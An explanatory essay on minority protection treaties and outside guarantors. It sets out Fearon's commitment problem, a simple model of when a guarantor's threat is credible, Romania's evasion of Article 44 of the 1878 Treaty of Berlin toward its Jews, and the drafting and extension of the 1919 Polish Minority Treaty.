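# Minority protection treaties and outside guarantors of weaker parties' rights

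## What an outside guarantee is and what problem it is meant to solve

In the minority treaties, made in 1919 and the years after, Poland and other European states promised fair treatment to their minorities, meaning citizens who differed from the majority in race, language or religion. Most of these states were new, enlarged or defeated in the First World War. The League of Nations, the international organisation created by the peace settlement, undertook to make sure the states kept their promises. Outside powers have made similar commitments before and since, to religious minorities in the Balkans, to the communities of Cyprus and to small countries such as Belgium.

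Poland signed the first of the treaties at Versailles on 28 June 1919. Some of its provisions are very specific (U.S. State Department, *Treaty between the Principal Allied and Associated Powers and Poland*, 1919). Under Article 9, in towns and districts where a considerable proportion of citizens spoke a language other than Polish, public primary schools would teach those citizens' children in their own language. Under Article 11, Jews would not have to break their Sabbath except for military service or public order, and Poland declared that it intended not to hold elections on Saturdays.

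A Jewish family in Warsaw or a German-speaking one in Poznań had reason to doubt these promises. Poland's delegates had protested bitterly, according to COJS's *June 28, 1919 Treaty of Versailles and Protection of Minorities*, and gave way because recognition of their state depended on it. Once recognised, the Polish government would run the schools, the courts and the police. The minorities could vote and complain, but they had no means of their own to make the government comply. A group or a state is the weaker party to a promise when it cannot enforce the promise by its own strength.

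The treaty addressed this problem in Article 12, which declared the promises to be "obligations of international concern" and put them under the guarantee of the League. A guarantee in this sense is an outside party's promise to make sure that someone else keeps a promise to a weaker party. The guarantor is the state, body or other agent that gives the guarantee. The family in Poznań now had promises from both Poland and the League, but it was no more able to enforce the League's promise than Poland's.

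### The commitment problem

The standard account of why such promises are hard to trust comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that because war is costly for both sides, there should always be some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. One reason he gave for their failure to reach it is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see the bargain, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and the other knows this.

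He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Expecting to meet repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot retaliate.

Fearon's second model, in which power shifts over time, is more relevant to minorities. In an invented example, two sides, A and B, divide something worth 1 every year. Each values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a fight would take everything from then on, but fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 1. This year B would have a 60 per cent chance of winning. From next year on, A will have grown stronger and B's chance will be only 20 per cent.

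Next year a fight will be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to B, the same as a tenth of the pie every year, so A will need to offer B only that tenth. Even if A also hands over the entire pie this year, B's total comes to 1.9. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so B fights. A permanent 60–40 split would leave both better off, giving B 6 instead of 5 and A 4 instead of 3. A would promise that split today but would have no reason to honour it next year, when B could no longer do much about a breach. Fearon's explanation is that the two lack a "third party capable of guaranteeing agreements".

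In Fearon's model, neither side is malicious, each understands the other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. Powell (2006) later refined the theory, arguing that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are also commitment problems and that a large, rapid shift in power underlies all of these commitment problems.

Fearon applied the argument to ethnic groups in "Commitment Problems and the Spread of Ethnic Conflict" (1998), a chapter in a volume edited by David Lake and Donald Rothchild. Lake and Rothchild had already set out its logic in *Containing Fear* (1996), where they explain that peace between groups rests on a kind of contract, written or merely understood, over rights, offices and resources. When the balance of power shifts, the checks that protected the weaker group are no longer enough. The stronger group may promise restraint, but nothing will stop it from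 breaking that promise once its power has grown. The declining group may therefore choose to fight while it still can. The break-up of a multi-ethnic state causes this sort of shift, because each group's strength then depends on its numbers within a smaller state.

Some contracts are self-enforcing because they leave the weaker group able to retaliate if the stronger one breaks them. Lake and Rothchild give as examples vetoes and power-sharing rules, minority control of important economic assets (as with the whites in South Africa and the Chinese in Malaysia), and an ethnic balance in the army or police. The Polish treaty gave the minorities schools and equality before the law, but no veto, no reserved offices and no share in the police. With so few safeguards inside the state, the minorities depended almost entirely on the outside guarantor to enforce the treaty.

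Fearon's models explain why people fight, so they should be applied with caution to interwar Europe, where many minorities were too small or too scattered to fight anyone. The commitment problem still leads such a group to doubt the promises made to it, but instead of fighting, it emigrates, puts up with its treatment, or looks abroad for a protector.

### Mediators, allies and protectors

Outsiders do several other things for weaker parties that look like guarantees, the most common being mediation. Mediation deals with what Lake and Rothchild call an information failure, a different obstacle to agreement in which each side bluffs about its strength and its wishes. A trusted mediator can find out what both would really accept. This is useful before a deal, but it doesn't help A and B above, who have no secrets from each other and need somebody who will still be there and willing to act in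 the second year.

A guarantee of minority rights involves a minority, its government, and an outside guarantor that promises to protect the minority from that government. In an alliance, by contrast, the parties promise to help each other against an outside enemy. A minority usually has nothing to offer the guarantor in return, which strongly affects how hard the guarantor will try to protect it.

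A guarantor leaves the government in place and steps in only when the guaranteed terms are breached, whereas in a protectorate the outsider takes over some of the governing. Fearon (2004), in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, counts Bosnia, Kosovo and northern Iraq as weak protectorates. The peacemakers of 1919 distinguished between the two arrangements and sometimes used both at once. According to a League of Nations document, when they separated the port of Danzig from Germany, they placed the Free City under the League's "protection" and its constitution under the League's "guarantee", with a High Commissioner to deal with disputes in the first instance.

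The closest everyday comparison is a surety for a loan. According to the commentary of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, a parent company that stands surety for a subsidiary's loan has to pay only if the subsidiary defaults. The League's guarantee differed in two ways. A surety can pay the debt itself, whereas the League could not open a German school in Poznań and had to get Poland to do it. A bank can also sue a surety that refuses to pay, but Article 12 gave the minorities no such claim against the League.

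### Joint and separate guarantees

When there are several guarantors, a great deal hangs on whether one of them may act without the rest. Under a separate guarantee each guarantor may enforce the promise alone. Under a joint guarantee they are bound only together, so that one reluctant member can excuse all the others; British ministers read the guarantee of Luxembourg's neutrality in this way in 1867, within weeks of signing it. (Contract lawyers use the words differently. In the principles of UNIDROIT (2016), debtors who each owe the whole debt are "joint and several", and "separate" debtors owe only a share.)

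The Polish treaty mixed the two. Any single member of the League Council, the executive body on which the League's great powers held permanent seats, had the right to raise a breach or the danger of one. A single member could also take a legal dispute with Poland to the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, and the Court's ruling would be final. Only the Council as a whole could take political action. Article 12 left it free to take whatever action it "may deem proper and effective", but the treaty did not oblige it to take any.

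### When the threat is worth believing

A small calculation shows what a guarantee has to do to work. Suppose a government would gain 30 by breaking its promise to a minority: it saves the money for the schools, say, and pleases the majority's voters. If the guarantor acts, whether by sanctions, a court case or troops, the government loses 80. Let p be the chance, in the government's own estimate, that the guarantor will act. Breaking the promise is then worth

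30 − 80p

which falls below zero only when p is greater than 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. Below that figure the government breaks its promise, however solemn the treaty. (This assumes that it keeps the 30 either way. If the guarantor's action also wiped out the gain, the threshold would drop to 30/110, about 27 per cent.)

The value of p depends on whether the guarantor would lose more by acting or by letting the breach pass. It might lose 50 in trade, soldiers or goodwill by acting. Its stake is what it would lose by letting the breach pass: quiet on its borders, its reputation for keeping its word, and the support of voters who sympathize with the minority. It acts only if the stake is larger than the loss from acting. With a stake of 20 it will not act, and a government that knows this will put p at zero. The size of the penalty then stops mattering, so a guarantor that could inflict a loss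 of 800 deters no better than one that could inflict 80.

A guarantor that has an interest in the minority but little strength also fails to protect it. A small neighbour with a stake of 60 that would lose 50 by acting will certainly act, but if it can do only 25 worth of harm, the government will accept that loss to gain 30 and carry on. Protection needs a guarantor that can do enough harm to deter the government and has its own reasons to act, and a distant great power often has little interest in another country's schoolchildren.

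The government usually has to guess the guarantor's stake. Suppose it thinks any value between 0 and 100 is equally likely. If acting costs 50, the guarantor will act half the time, which is above the 37.5 per cent needed for the promise to hold. If the cost rises to 70, because the government has rearmed or the guarantor has trouble elsewhere, the chance drops to 30 per cent and the promise fails, even though nobody has renounced or changed the treaty.

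The same calculation can be applied to several guarantors. Suppose there are three, each with a 60 per cent chance of being willing to act, independently of the others. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. If all three must agree, the chance falls to 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, and the government breaks its promise. Real guarantors are not independent. Each may hold back in the hope that another will take on the burden, so 94 per cent is too high an estimate for guarantors who may act alone.

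The arithmetic shows that the guarantor has a commitment problem too. Promising to act is easy at signature, when it helps to close a deal, but keeping the promise years later is hard. Lake and Rothchild warn that an intervention which the parties expect to fade "may be worse than no intervention at all". A plausible reason is that a weaker party that trusts the guarantee may give up options it cannot recover, such as its weapons or its chance to leave.

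### Three ways to fail

The calculation most directly predicts that a guarantor will fail by doing nothing. Fearon surveyed how Western powers responded to separatist wars up to the early 2000s and found many cases in which they disapproved but did little or nothing. Sometimes they lacked interest, as with the Kurds in Turkey or the Tamils in Sri Lanka, and sometimes the state was too powerful, as with Russia in Chechnya or China in Tibet. These reasons correspond to the low stake and the high cost in the example. Most of these groups had no formal guarantee, so the cases show that outside powers tend towards inaction, but not how far a signed promise would have reduced that tendency.

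A guarantor may also act for its own ends. The outsider with the largest stake in a minority is often its kin state, a state whose majority shares the minority's nationality. Germany was the kin state of the Germans in Poland, and COJS recounts that Germans were preparing to invoke minority rights on behalf of Germans beyond the new borders even before the peace treaty was complete. A kin state has reason to act, but its interest may be in territory or in keeping a neighbour weak. Carment, James and Taydas (2006), in *Who Intervenes*, list the forms that outside support in ethnic conflicts can take, from diplomatic recognition and money to arms, sanctuary and direct intervention, and they note that the motives may be only remotely connected to the conflict. This makes it hard to choose between joint and separate guarantees. Letting each guarantor act alone makes it more likely that one will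 act, but it also gives a pretext to a guarantor that the others would have restrained.

Finally, a guarantee can fail because of how the weaker party responds to it, which the calculation left out. Protection can lead the protected party to take risks it would otherwise avoid, a problem insurers call moral hazard. A minority's leaders who expect rescue may turn down a fair compromise, or start a revolt they could not win alone. Fearon argues that if outside powers step in once violence passes a certain level, they reward movements for reaching that level. He is mainly criticizing partition, the carving of new states out of old ones, and does not conclude that outsiders should keep out. He would have them set clearer standards for the treatment of minorities and threaten sanctions against states that violate them, possibly including support for the oppressed group. A guarantor that responds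 to the government's breach gives the minority much less reason to provoke a fight than one that responds to bloodshed, although a minority can sometimes provoke the breach as well.

### What counts as a guarantee that held

A guarantee held if the weaker party enjoyed the promised rights over a span of years and the guarantor made some difference to that. Both conditions are needed, because the guarantor deserves little credit if the government never wished to disturb the minority in the first place. A guarantor may also send notes, convene committees and win cases but still fail to keep the minority's schools open.

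The second half is much harder to establish. A threat that works perfectly leaves no trace, since the breach never happens, and a long record of interventions may mean either that the guarantor was diligent or that nobody feared it. Statistical studies of guarantees face the same problem. For a single case, the best evidence is usually indirect: a government withdraws a measure after the guarantor objects, its officials argue among themselves about what the guarantor will tolerate, or the minority's position worsens soon after the guarantee lapses. If a similar group under the same government had no guarantor, comparing the two groups also helps. The answer can also differ from one right to the next, because a government that gives way over a school may hold out over land or public jobs, where it has more to gain from a breach.

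## Romania's Jews and Article 44 of the Treaty of Berlin, 1878

Romania's constitution of 1866 allowed only Christians to become citizens. The country was a recent union of the principalities of Moldavia and Wallachia and was still formally part of the Ottoman Empire. About 134,000 Jews lived there in 1860. In 1878 the great powers of Europe made equal rights for Jews a condition of recognizing Romania's independence. Romania won recognition within two years, but almost all of its Jews remained without citizenship until after the First World War.

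The powers had already tried once, in the Convention of Paris of 1858, which placed the principalities under their joint protection. Article 46 gave political rights to Christians and left it to later legislation to extend those rights to other faiths. Wolf (1919) writes in *Notes on the Diplomatic History of the Jewish Question*, a collection of documents for the peacemakers of 1919, that the powers agreed to this on an express pledge of gradual emancipation. Wolf campaigned for Romania's Jews, and his commentary is partisan. A civil code of 1865 opened a route to citizenship, but the prince who introduced the code lost his throne the next year, and the new constitution closed that route.

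Some Jews in Romania did have a foreign state to protect them. *Great Britain, British Jews, and the International Protection of Romanian Jews, 1900–1914* (Matikainen, 2006) reports that after a mob plundered a synagogue in the port of Galaţi in 1868, Romania paid the Austrian consul compensation for thirty injured Jews who were Austrian subjects. Several other victims had no such protection and received nothing. This is only one incident, but both groups were attacked in the same riot, under the same government.

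### The condition set at Berlin

Romania fought alongside Russia against the Ottomans in 1877 and declared its independence. At the Congress of Berlin the following summer, the French delegate, Waddington, proposed that the powers recognize that independence only if Romania accepted religious equality, as Serbia had to. Every other power agreed. Article 43 of the treaty recognized Romania's independence on the conditions set out in Articles 44 and 45. Article 44 barred Romania from denying anyone civil or political rights, public office or the right to practise a trade because of religion. Article 45 required Romania to hand southern Bessarabia to Russia.

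Romania gave up the territory that year. Russia wanted it badly and still had troops in the region, and anyone could see whether the transfer had taken place. Compliance with Article 44 was harder to verify. The article banned religious discrimination but did not define who was a Romanian, so Romania could treat its Jews as foreigners, deny them citizens' rights on the ground of nationality, and claim that religion had nothing to do with it.

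According to the minutes of 10 July 1878, which Wolf reprints, the drafting committee had struggled with the case of Romania's Jews because their nationality was undetermined. Count de Launay of Italy proposed a sentence making them Romanian nationals automatically unless they belonged to another state. Bismarck, the German chancellor, who was presiding, objected to reopening anything the Congress had decided, and de Launay settled for having his sentence put in the minutes.

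### How Romania kept its Jews foreign

The Romanian government first tried to get Article 44 dropped and then bargained for a year and a half over what it meant. On 25 October 1879 it promulgated a new Article 7 of the constitution. Under the opening sentence, which closely follows the treaty, religious belief was no obstacle to acquiring civil and political rights (translated in the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Berlin Congress*). The rest of the article dealt with the naturalization of foreigners, and Romania counted its Jews as foreigners.

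An applicant for naturalization had to petition the government, declaring his capital and occupation, then live in the country for another ten years and prove himself useful to it. Parliament could waive the ten years for inventors, for founders of large businesses, and for people born in Romania to resident parents who had never had foreign protection. Even they needed an individual act of parliament. The only Jews Romania naturalized as a group were those who had served in the war of independence.

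The case of Lazăr Şaineanu, a well-known scholar, shows what naturalization by individual act could involve. According to Matikainen, the Senate rejected his application in 1891. The lower house approved it in 1895, after the king spoke up for him, and the Senate approved it in 1899. It then emerged that both houses had to vote in the same session. The lower house voted again in December 1900 and rejected him, and he moved to Paris.

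Neagoe (2013), in *Documentary Testimonies regarding the Changing of Article 7 in the Constitution*, counts 85 Jews naturalized between 1879 and 1900, from about 370 applications. This figure, which evidently excludes the veterans, averages about four a year, at a time when Romania had 266,652 Jews (1899 census). The parliamentary session of 1902–03 naturalized another 14 or 16, depending on the source, which was more than in the years just before. If later sessions kept up that pace, the total by 1914 would have been about 300.

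Citizenship mattered because many Romanian laws restricted "foreigners", though they rarely mentioned Jews. Foreigners could not buy rural land, work for the state railways or practise law. Their children paid school fees and got only the places that Romanian children had left, and the Jewish share of pupils in state primary schools fell from 15.5 per cent in 1891 to 5.5 per cent in 1900. The army conscripted Jews on the same terms as citizens but did not let them become officers.

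### Why the powers recognized Romania anyway

Austria-Hungary, Russia and Italy recognized Romania without waiting for full compliance. Austria-Hungary wanted normal relations with its neighbour, and a separate treaty protected its own Jewish subjects there. Russia could hardly insist on compliance when it had its own laws against Jews. Britain, France and Germany still withheld recognition, and the longer they did so, the greater their disadvantage against the powers that had recognized Romania.

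Britain had never been keen to wait, because it wanted a commercial treaty and a Romania strong enough to help get the Russian troops out of the region. It held back mainly to act together with Germany and France. France gave way on the assumption that emancipation would come gradually.

Germany had pressed hardest for strict enforcement, but it was also in a dispute with Romania over railways. In 1868 a German entrepreneur, Bethel Henry Strousberg, had won a concession to build Romanian railways, and in 1870 he announced that he could not pay the interest due to his investors. Romania wanted to buy the lines cheaply. According to Matikainen, who draws on the historians Medlicott and Stern, Bismarck used the Jewish question to force a better price for the German shareholders. Stern disputes parts of Medlicott's reading of Bismarck's role. In autumn 1879 Germany also allied with Austria, which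 wanted the matter closed. The Romanian parliament ratified the railway settlement on 2 February 1880, and the three powers recognized Romania eighteen days later.

The governments sent Romania an identic note, meaning that each sent the same text. They wrote that they could not regard the new Article 7 as "a complete fulfilment" of what the powers had intended, particularly because it required individual naturalization. They still recognized Romania, trusting its assurances that it would move closer to their intentions.

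The British government described the outcome more favourably at home. On 23 February the MP Serjeant Simon asked whether it had accepted a measure that would help at most 2,000 of some 250,000 Jews. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that Romania had adopted "substantially the language of the Treaty". This was true of the first sentence of Article 7. He added that he expected Romania to apply the change in a liberal spirit.

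### Protests after 1880

Diplomats gave little attention to the status of Romania's Jews for the next twenty years. The issue returned in March 1902, when Romania passed a Trades Law requiring foreign artisans to prove that their home countries gave Romanians the same right to work. Romania's Jews had no other country, so they could not prove this. They could still apply to a chamber of commerce for a permit, but the British minister in Bucharest thought the chambers were too hostile for this to help much.

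In July 1902, Britain was treating Article 44 as a joint guarantee. When asked what the article obliged Britain to do, the Foreign Office answered that the obligation rested with Romania, which was responsible to the signatories. It said that it had made representations and would continue to, but had no reason to think the other signatories would favour joint action (Hansard, 1902).

The strongest protest came from the United States, which had not signed the treaty. Jewish leaders in New York had taken the matter to President Roosevelt, and on 11 August his Secretary of State, John Hay, sent a note to the European powers. He argued that Romania was driving destitute people to America, which made the United States an interested party. Historians dispute how far Hay and Roosevelt also wanted to win Jewish votes. Either way, the Americans had practical reasons to care what happened in Romania,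 but only signatories could claim a treaty right to intervene, and most of them saw little reason to use it.

Britain passed the note on and asked whether the other powers would join a protest. France said it would join if all the others did. Italy advised caution, Austria thought the treaty did not apply to the case, and Germany and Russia refused.

That September Romania exempted stateless people from having to prove reciprocity, which let Jewish artisans obtain permits in the normal way. Wolf credits the threat of a joint protest. The timing fits, but Matikainen's chronology casts doubt on whether the note was decisive. Romania had postponed enforcement months earlier. By April its treasury bonds had fallen in Berlin, the German press was attacking the law, and ministers negotiating a foreign loan were already promising that Jews would not count as foreigners under the law. Fear for the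 loan is at least as good an explanation. The concession did not change the Jews' citizenship status.

A better opportunity came in 1913, when Romania annexed part of Bulgaria after the Second Balkan War and wanted the powers to approve the new border. British Jewish organisations asked the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, to make approval depend on a clause granting full rights to everyone in the new territory who had no other nationality. The clause was close to the sentence de Launay had proposed 35 years earlier. Grey agreed to consult the other powers and repeated this assurance in late July 1914, within a week of the outbreak of war.

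### Romania's own case

Romania's governments argued that they were defending a small nation against mass immigration. The Jewish population doubled between 1860 and 1899, while the total population grew by 54 per cent. Many of the newcomers had fled Russian rule. Jews made up 10.5 per cent of the population of Moldavia and half the population of its capital, Iaşi, far above their share in any western country that criticised Romania's treatment of them.

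This might justify border controls or a residence requirement for new arrivals, but it is a poor reason to refuse citizenship to people born in the country. Britain would have accepted citizenship for the native-born alone, whom Serjeant Simon numbered at about 200,000. Jewish organisations abroad rejected any such division, which gave Romania less reason to offer it. Emigration then tested the argument. By 1912 the number of Jews had fallen to about 241,000 while the total population had risen by more than a million, yet Romania still did not relax its policy.

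The economic argument was that Jews dominated trade and would soon own the land as well. They made up about a fifth of the country's merchants and artisans, and three-quarters of the merchants in Iaşi, so Romanian shopkeepers and craftsmen did face real competition. But the state had helped create this concentration by barring Jews from landownership, public office and the legal profession, and most Jewish communities were poor. Romania also limited Jewish places in its schools, which a wish to protect craftsmen from competition hardly explains.

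Silvestru (2008), in *Opportunistic Politicking and "Necessary Nationalism" in Romania*, criticizes both the Romanian historians who explain the policy as national interest and the Western historians who attribute it to caprice. He argues that political manoeuvring did as much as nationalism to make the question so prominent after 1878.

Romania's argument from sovereignty was stronger. It held that by recognizing it, the powers had accepted its version of Jewish rights and lost any right to intervene. Matikainen finds this correct on a strict reading of the treaty. Article 44 had no equivalent to the provision in Article 61 that required the Ottoman government to report its reforms for the Armenians to the powers, who would "superintend their application". Romania could also fairly complain that nobody had imposed such terms on Russia, where Jews lived under comparable restrictions.

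Romania was inconsistent in its objection to outside interference. In 1900 it asked the powers to support it against Bulgaria, which had failed to demolish fortresses as the Treaty of Berlin required. At the peace conference of 1913 its prime minister called a general guarantee of religious liberty unnecessary, but then obtained written guarantees for the Koutzo-Vlachs, a people in neighbouring states who were akin to the Romanians.

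### The same clause in Bulgaria and Serbia

The treaty imposed almost identical wording on Bulgaria and Serbia, and both complied, according to the Jewish Encyclopedia. In 1913 the British Jewish organisations, which had every reason to look for breaches, wrote that Jews in both countries had had no cause for complaint for many years. Serbia had restricted Jews before 1878, and its prince promised the Congress to abolish the last of the restrictions, so the condition probably made some difference there.

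Compliance was also easier for both countries because they had far fewer Jews than Romania, and equality threatened few voters or traders. Their governments had little to gain from breaking the clause, so it was enough even without a means of enforcement.

### One lever, used once

The powers could influence Romania by withholding recognition, but only until they granted it. They could not then withdraw it without a crisis that none of them wanted, and they could not hold back part of it until the naturalizations had taken place. In Fearon's terms, recognition was the shift in power that made Romania's promise of emancipation worthless, because Romania had good reason to make the promise before recognition and very little reason to keep it afterwards.

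The German railway shareholders faced the same problem and got much better terms. They received government securities backed by mortgages on the railways and by revenue from the state tobacco monopoly, and the Romanian parliament ratified the deal before Germany recognized the country. If Romania later defaulted, the shareholders could claim against this collateral, whereas the Jews had only assurances about what future parliaments would do.

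De Launay's sentence would have given Romania's Jews protection closer to what the shareholders had, because the treaty itself would have made them citizens and Romania would have had to take their citizenship away openly. The minority treaties of 1919 did make citizenship automatic, but in 1938 Romania began revoking it for many Jews. A right to supervise would have been a weaker safeguard. The powers had such a right on behalf of the Armenians and used it, sometimes jointly, to press for reforms, but it did not prevent the genocide that began in 1915.

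## The Polish Minority Treaty of 1919 and the states it was extended to

The peace conference of 1919 tried to give the peoples of central and eastern Europe their own states, but they were too intermingled for any border to separate them. *The League of Nations and the Protection of Minorities* cites a contemporary count of about 16.8 million people living outside their kin states, 7.6 million of them Germans. On 31 May 1919 the American president, Woodrow Wilson, argued to the smaller states that if the great powers were to guarantee the peace, they could fairly ask for safeguards, because nothing was "more likely to disturb the peace of the world" than the treatment minorities might receive.

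Jews had no kin state, and in Poland they were already being attacked. In November 1918 Polish soldiers and civilians killed more than fifty Jews in Lwów after Polish forces took the city from the Ukrainians. In April 1919 Polish troops in Pińsk shot 35 Jewish men they had arrested at a meeting.

Jewish organisations in the West had been preparing for a peace conference since early in the war. The Joint Foreign Committee's *Report of the Delegation of the Jews of the British Empire* (1920) describes the lessons they drew from Romania. A new treaty would have to close the loophole that had let Romania call its Jews foreigners, and provide a guarantee that did not require all the signatories to act together. On 21 February 1919 the Jewish delegation from the British Empire, with Lucien Wolf as its secretary, submitted a general formula for emancipation and a special article for Romania.

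Many Jews from eastern Europe wanted more than equal citizenship. They asked for recognition as a nationality with its own institutions, which the drafters refused. According to COJS's *June 16, 1919 Pogroms*, the drafters wrote "racial" instead of "national" because they did not want to give minorities any advantage that the majority might justly resent.

### Paderewski's objections and Clemenceau's answer

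The leaders of the great powers assigned the drafting of the treaty to a Committee on New States, led by the French diplomat Philippe Berthelot. Article 93 of the peace treaty with Germany already committed Poland to accept whatever minority provisions the powers thought necessary. In mid-June Poland's prime minister, Ignacy Paderewski, objected to signing any such treaty.

The US State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Held at President Wilson's House* (1919) for 21 June records Berthelot's reply that it was useless to redraft individual articles to satisfy Paderewski, who did not want Poland to make a pledge to the powers or to answer to the League for breaking it. Paderewski's more specific complaints were that the clauses on Jews would place them outside the national community, that Germany owed no matching duties to its Poles, and that Article 1 interfered with Poland's constitution.

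The Committee offered five changes, and the powers accepted them. The school and Jewish clauses would no longer rank as fundamental law. A majority of the League Council could modify the treaty, and the great powers would have to accept its decision. The Committee also narrowed the language rights in state schools and made clear that the Sabbath clause did not excuse Jews from military service.

Berthelot also defended the guarantee as considerate towards Poland, pointing out that only a state on the League Council could take a case to the Court and that the minorities themselves had no direct appeal. The drafters thus deliberately kept the minorities from enforcing the treaty themselves, to make it easier for Poland to accept.

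Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister and president of the conference, sent Paderewski the final text on 24 June. In his *Letter Addressed to M. Paderewski by the President of the Conference* (1919), he denied that the treaty was a "fresh departure", arguing that Europe's great powers had long attached conditions when they recognized a new state or approved a large gain of territory. His examples included the conditions placed on Serbia in 1878, the Dutch kingdom's promises about the Belgian provinces in 1814, and Greece's promise to protect Muslims when it annexed Thessaly. He added that Poland owed its independence to the powers' sacrifices and would depend on their support for the League to keep its territory.

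Clemenceau admitted that the old guarantees had been "in practice ineffective" and that great powers could use them as a pretext to interfere. His remedy was to make the League the guarantor and send disputes to a court.

Clemenceau's precedents were real but selective. The Joint Foreign Committee points out that the powers of 1878 attached no such condition to Russia's gain of Bessarabia. Clemenceau also weakened his own distinction between the powers and the League three days later, on 27 June, the day before the signing. When Paderewski worried that the League might not always be controlled by people with the same motives as the leaders in Paris, Clemenceau replied that its Council could in effect consist of the same people. The exchange appears in the US State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Held at President Wilson's House* (1919) for that day.

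### What Poland promised

The citizenship articles addressed Romania's evasion most directly. Under Article 3, German, Austrian, Hungarian and Russian nationals living habitually in Polish territory became Polish automatically, "without the requirement of any formality". Article 4 extended this to people born there to resident parents, even if they now lived elsewhere. Under Article 6, anyone born in Poland without another nationality was also Polish, so statelessness could not pass from parent to child as it had in Romania. People could choose another nationality open to them, but those who did generally had to move within a year. Officials could still dispute who counted as a habitual resident, and one such dispute reached the Permanent Court in 1923.

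Romania had used a constitutional amendment to evade its treaty obligations. Article 1 of the Polish treaty was meant to prevent a repeat by making Articles 2 to 8 fundamental laws that no other law or official act could override.

Article 2 promised every inhabitant, including foreigners, protection of life and liberty and freedom of religion. But according to the United Nations' *The International Protection of Minorities under the League of Nations* (1947), the League's guarantee covered only members of racial, religious or linguistic minorities, so a Pole persecuted for his politics could not rely on it.

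Article 7 gave all Polish nationals equal civil and political rights. Its examples of these rights, from holding public office to practising a trade, came almost word for word from the Treaty of Berlin, but the Polish treaty, unlike the earlier one, had first settled who was a national. Article 8 required equal treatment "in law and in fact", which made it harder to defend a neutrally worded law that hurt only a minority.

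Poland could have an official language, but it could not restrict the use of other languages in private life, business, worship, the press or public meetings. It also had to provide "adequate facilities" for minorities to use their own languages in court. Minorities could run schools and charities at their own expense. Poland could make Polish a compulsory subject in the state primary schools that taught in a minority's language. Where minorities were numerous enough, they were entitled to an "equitable share" of public money for education, religion and charity.

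The treaty did not define the "considerable proportion" of non-Polish speakers that entitled a district to schools teaching in their own language. Poland's own laws would set it, subject to League supervision. German-speakers had a right to such schooling only in territory that had belonged to Germany before the war. Clemenceau told Paderewski that Germans elsewhere in Poland would have to depend on the Polish government's generosity, as Polish-speakers in Germany depended on Germany's.

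Besides protecting the Sabbath, the treaty let Jewish communities appoint committees to distribute their share of school funds and run the schools, under the state's general control. The drafters deliberately limited these rights. James Headlam-Morley, the British member of the Committee, wanted all teaching above primary level to be in Polish, so that Yiddish would not become one of the country's national languages. The British Jewish delegation had also asked for a right to work on Sundays, but the treaty does not include one, so an observant Jewish shopkeeper could lose two days' trade a week under a Sunday-closing law.

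Under Article 12, unwilling powers could no longer block a complaint at the outset, as Germany and Russia had in 1902. But the article did not determine how far willing powers would use their right to raise a breach or go to the Court. The United States lost its place among the potential enforcers at once, because it never joined the League and its Senate never considered the Polish treaty.

On 27 June the conference's lawyers noticed a further weakness. Poland could ratify the peace with Germany, take the territory and leave the minority treaty unratified. Paderewski assured the leaders that his parliament would ratify both treaties, and they took no action. The parliament ratified both within five weeks.

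At the same meeting the powers decided to help equip the Polish army and authorized Poland to use it in Eastern Galicia, where most of the people were Ukrainian. The powers wanted Poland to be strong and to treat its minorities well, but they could be expected to put strength first if the two aims conflicted.

The powers kept one source of leverage over Poland for a time. According to the treaty's preamble, as printed by the U.S. State Department, they had already recognized Poland but would decide its remaining borders later. They accepted its eastern frontier in March 1923, and after that Poland needed much less from them.

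### The seventeen states and territories

The Polish treaty became the model for the others. The United Nations counts seventeen states and self-governing territories with obligations to protect minorities, from Finland's Åland Islands to Iraq.

| How they took on the obligations | States and territories |
|---|---|
| Separate treaties with the Allied powers | Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and Romania (1919); Greece (1920) |
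| Peace treaties after defeat | Austria and Bulgaria (1919); Hungary (1920); Turkey (1923) |
| Declarations or agreements before the League Council | Albania and Finland, for Åland only (1921); Lithuania (1922); Latvia and Estonia (1923); Iraq (1932) |
| Special conventions | Free City of Danzig (1920); Germany, for Upper Silesia only (1922) |

The rights were much the same everywhere, with some local additions. Czechoslovakia promised self-government to the Ruthenians in the east of the country, and Romania promised the Saxons and Szeklers of Transylvania control over their schools and religious affairs.

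The League admitted Albania and the Baltic states before it obtained their declarations, although the United Nations study describes the declarations as a condition of joining. Latvia and Estonia joined in September 1921 and did not settle their terms until 1923. Iraq made its declaration before it joined.

### Why there was no general duty

An early plan for the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, included a clause on minorities, which *The League of Nations and the Protection of Minorities* describes as a ban on discrimination by any member, "both in fact and in law". The minority clause in Wilson's drafts of January 1919 applied only to new states and states seeking admission, so the founding powers would have been exempt. The final Covenant does not mention minorities.

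Headlam-Morley said he opposed a general clause because it would have let the League take up the cause of the Chinese in Liverpool, Catholics in France, French Canadians and, more seriously for Britain, the Irish. He accepted that some injustice might go unremedied without the clause, but thought this better than giving the League a right to interfere in every country.

Other proposals for equality also failed. An article on religious freedom was dropped in February, after Japan proposed adding race to it. In April, eleven of the seventeen members of the drafting commission voted for a Japanese amendment on the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals, but Wilson, as chair, ruled that it needed unanimity. In 1922 the League's Assembly expressed the hope that states without treaty obligations would treat their minorities at least as well as the treaties required, but this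 was not binding.

Germany was a defeated great power, so the conference could have bound it more easily than Britain or France. The Committee saw little need for a minority clause, since it expected few settled Polish communities to remain in Germany, while more than 800,000 Germans would come under Polish rule. It conceded that it would have asked for one if it had known earlier that there would be a plebiscite in Upper Silesia, a mixed border region.

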